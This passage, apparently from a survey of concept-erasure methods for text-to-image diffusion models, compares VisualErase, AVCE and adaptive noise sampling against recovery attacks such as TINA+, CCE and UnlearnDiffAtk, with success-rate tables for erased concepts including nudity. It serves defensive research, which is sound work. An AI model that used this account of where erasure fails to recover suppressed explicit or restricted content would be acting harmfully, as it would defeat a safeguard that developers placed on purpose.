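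Trying a different probe would be more informative than running another audit. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that other probes might find traces theirs misses, and that they did not test adaptive attacks or recovery by further fine-tuning.

AVCE could be combined with an adaptive target in two ways. An AET-based target could replace the empty-prompt prediction in the first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$, or a developer could add AVCE's self-attention edit to AEGIS. AEGIS penalises movement away from the original weights, so the developer would have to make the edit first and measure the penalty from the edited weights.

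### VisualErase: a target made from two pictures

VisualErase directly trains the model's response to an empty prompt, using pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and one edited to remove it. For Van Gogh, the edited picture shows the same scene realistically. For Taylor Swift, the edit replaces her face with an invented one, and for nudity, it adds clothes.

Let $z^{\text{src}}$ and $z^{\text{ref}}$ be the latents of the original and edited pictures. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to the original, giving $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise. The target is the noise prediction that would lead from this noisy latent to the edited picture:

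$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,\big(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second form shows what the model learns. It should treat every difference between the two pictures as extra noise and remove it.

In a latent with two numbers, suppose the original picture is $(3,1)$, the edited one is $(1,1)$ and the noise is $(0.5,-0.5)$. With $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, the target is about $(3.17,-0.5)$. The target's second number equals the true noise because the second number is the same in both pictures. Its first number is much larger than the true noise, so removing the predicted noise also removes the concept.

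This is a replacement target, but it comes from an edited picture instead of the frozen model's response to another word. The target stays fixed for each pair and noise sample, and VisualErase doesn't search for adversarial prompts or a better target. It trains the model to predict this target for both the picture's own prompt and an empty prompt. A retention loss keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to the original ones.

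Tests on Van Gogh's style show which part matters:

| Training | TINA+ recovery | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the picture's prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Target for the empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with the retention loss | 0% | 14.7 |

Making the target from images did almost nothing on its own to protect against TINA+. Training the empty-prompt response provided the protection, and the retention loss then reversed most of the damage to other images.

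Another test bears on the argument that edits to cross-attention can't reach visual knowledge. Training only two of the four sets of cross-attention weights left TINA+ recovery at 46%, but training all four cut it to 2%. The training's coverage seems to matter at least as much as which layers it changes.

Xiang and colleagues compared VisualErase with the adversarially trained methods under seven attacks. The table shows three of them, and gives the nudity results under two rules for counting a success:

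| Concept | Attack | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | UnlearnDiffAtk | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh | CCE | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Van Gogh | TINA+ | 68% | 46% | 0% |
| Nudity, usual detector | UnlearnDiffAtk | 23.2% | 25.4% | 30.5% |
| Nudity, usual detector | CCE | 76.8% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Nudity, usual detector | TINA+ | 92.4% | 97.5% | 19.5% |
| Nudity, stricter rule | UnlearnDiffAtk | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
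| Nudity, stricter rule | CCE | 49.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Nudity, stricter rule | TINA+ | 44.9% | 47.5% | 0% |

With the usual detector, VisualErase does slightly worse than AdvUnlearn and STEREO against UnlearnDiffAtk and much better against the other two attacks. Xiang and colleagues introduced a stricter rule because the detector often flagged armour, male torsos and puppets. Under this rule, an attack succeeds only if a vision-language model also judges explicit anatomy to be recognisable. Blurred images, which VisualErase sometimes produces, don't count as successes.

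The rule produced no false positives on 83 labelled images, but it missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity, and the researchers chose its thresholds using the same images. Under this rule, TINA+ succeeded on only 42.4% of pictures even with the unedited model. VisualErase's 0% is therefore a smaller drop than the detector's figures for other methods would suggest, but still a large one. STEREO's 47.5% is no better than the unedited model's score.

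Training to erase Van Gogh took 14.2 minutes, compared with 30.0 for STEREO, not counting the time to prepare the pictures. Erasure raised the FID from 14.0 to 14.7, better than STEREO's 15.8.

Training and testing overlap much more directly here than in AVCE. TINA+ gives the model noisy versions of concept pictures with an empty prompt, and VisualErase trains on that kind of input. Largely the same people built TINA+ and VisualErase. It would help to know how VisualErase performs on pictures from a different source, with neutral prompts other than the empty one, and after further fine-tuning. The 0% under CCE is better evidence that the protection generalises, because VisualErase's training involved no search for embeddings.

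VisualErase competes directly with AEGIS as a choice of target. A developer could combine them by using AEGIS's target for the prompt and the picture-based target for the empty prompt, but this would lose a useful property of VisualErase. When VisualErase succeeds, the model makes the same prediction for both prompts, which leaves no difference for guidance to amplify or a negative prompt to reverse. AEGIS's negated target would bring that difference back. VisualErase needs pictures of the concept and a way to edit them, whereas AEGIS needs only the concept's name.

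### Training on the starting noises where erasure fails

An erased concept can also return without an attack. The same prompt gives a different image for each random starting noise, and an erased model may suppress the concept with one noise but produce it with another. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured this with 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity. They excluded the prompts that produced nudity with the benchmark's own starting noise, then ran the rest with 20 other starting noises. Nudity appeared in 7% of the new images with ESD and 25% with Adversarial Preservation.

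Testing with one starting noise doesn't necessarily understate the overall failure rate. ESD failed on 14.0% of images with the benchmark's noise and 12.75% with the larger set. However, passing once doesn't show that a particular prompt is safe.

Their remedy, adaptive noise sampling, changes which images the model trains on. Before each weight update, the current model generates 20 complete images for the erased concept from different starting noises. A classifier gives each image a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the concept. The weight of image $i$ in the erasing loss is

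$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{\bar A + \gamma}$$

where $\bar A$ is the average score and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training then uses only the four images with the largest weights.

Suppose four of the 20 images score 0.9 and the others score 0.05. The average is 0.22, so the weights are about 4.1 for the four high-scoring images and 0.23 for the rest. Ordinary training would use four fifths of its updates on starting noises that already produce harmless images, while adaptive sampling uses all its updates on the four that fail.

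Among 4,000 test images, the number with nudity fell from 510 to 201 for ESD and from 1,142 to 638 for Adversarial Preservation. ESD's FID improved slightly, from 18.49 to 18.32, but Adversarial Preservation's worsened from 16.70 to 17.75. The benefits were less clear for objects. Three of the four methods erased the target object slightly less completely, although all four preserved other objects better.

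These results are less susceptible to training on the test because Komaei Koma and colleagues used one nudity detector to choose the images and another to judge the finished models. People who checked 20,000 images largely agreed with the second detector.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also report that adaptive sampling lowered the success rates of two text attacks, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. But the method doesn't train the empty-prompt response, so there is little reason to expect it to stop TINA+.

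Of the methods in this section, adaptive noise sampling would be the easiest to combine with AEGIS, because it changes neither the target nor the loss. It could also reduce a weakness that AEGIS shares with ESD, which is that the training images show less of the concept as erasure proceeds. Choosing starting noises that still produce the concept would keep it in those images for longer, and the search for the AET could use the same images. This would require more computation and a reliable detector for the concept. Testing 20 candidates at each of AEGIS's 1,000 updates would mean generating 20,000 complete images.
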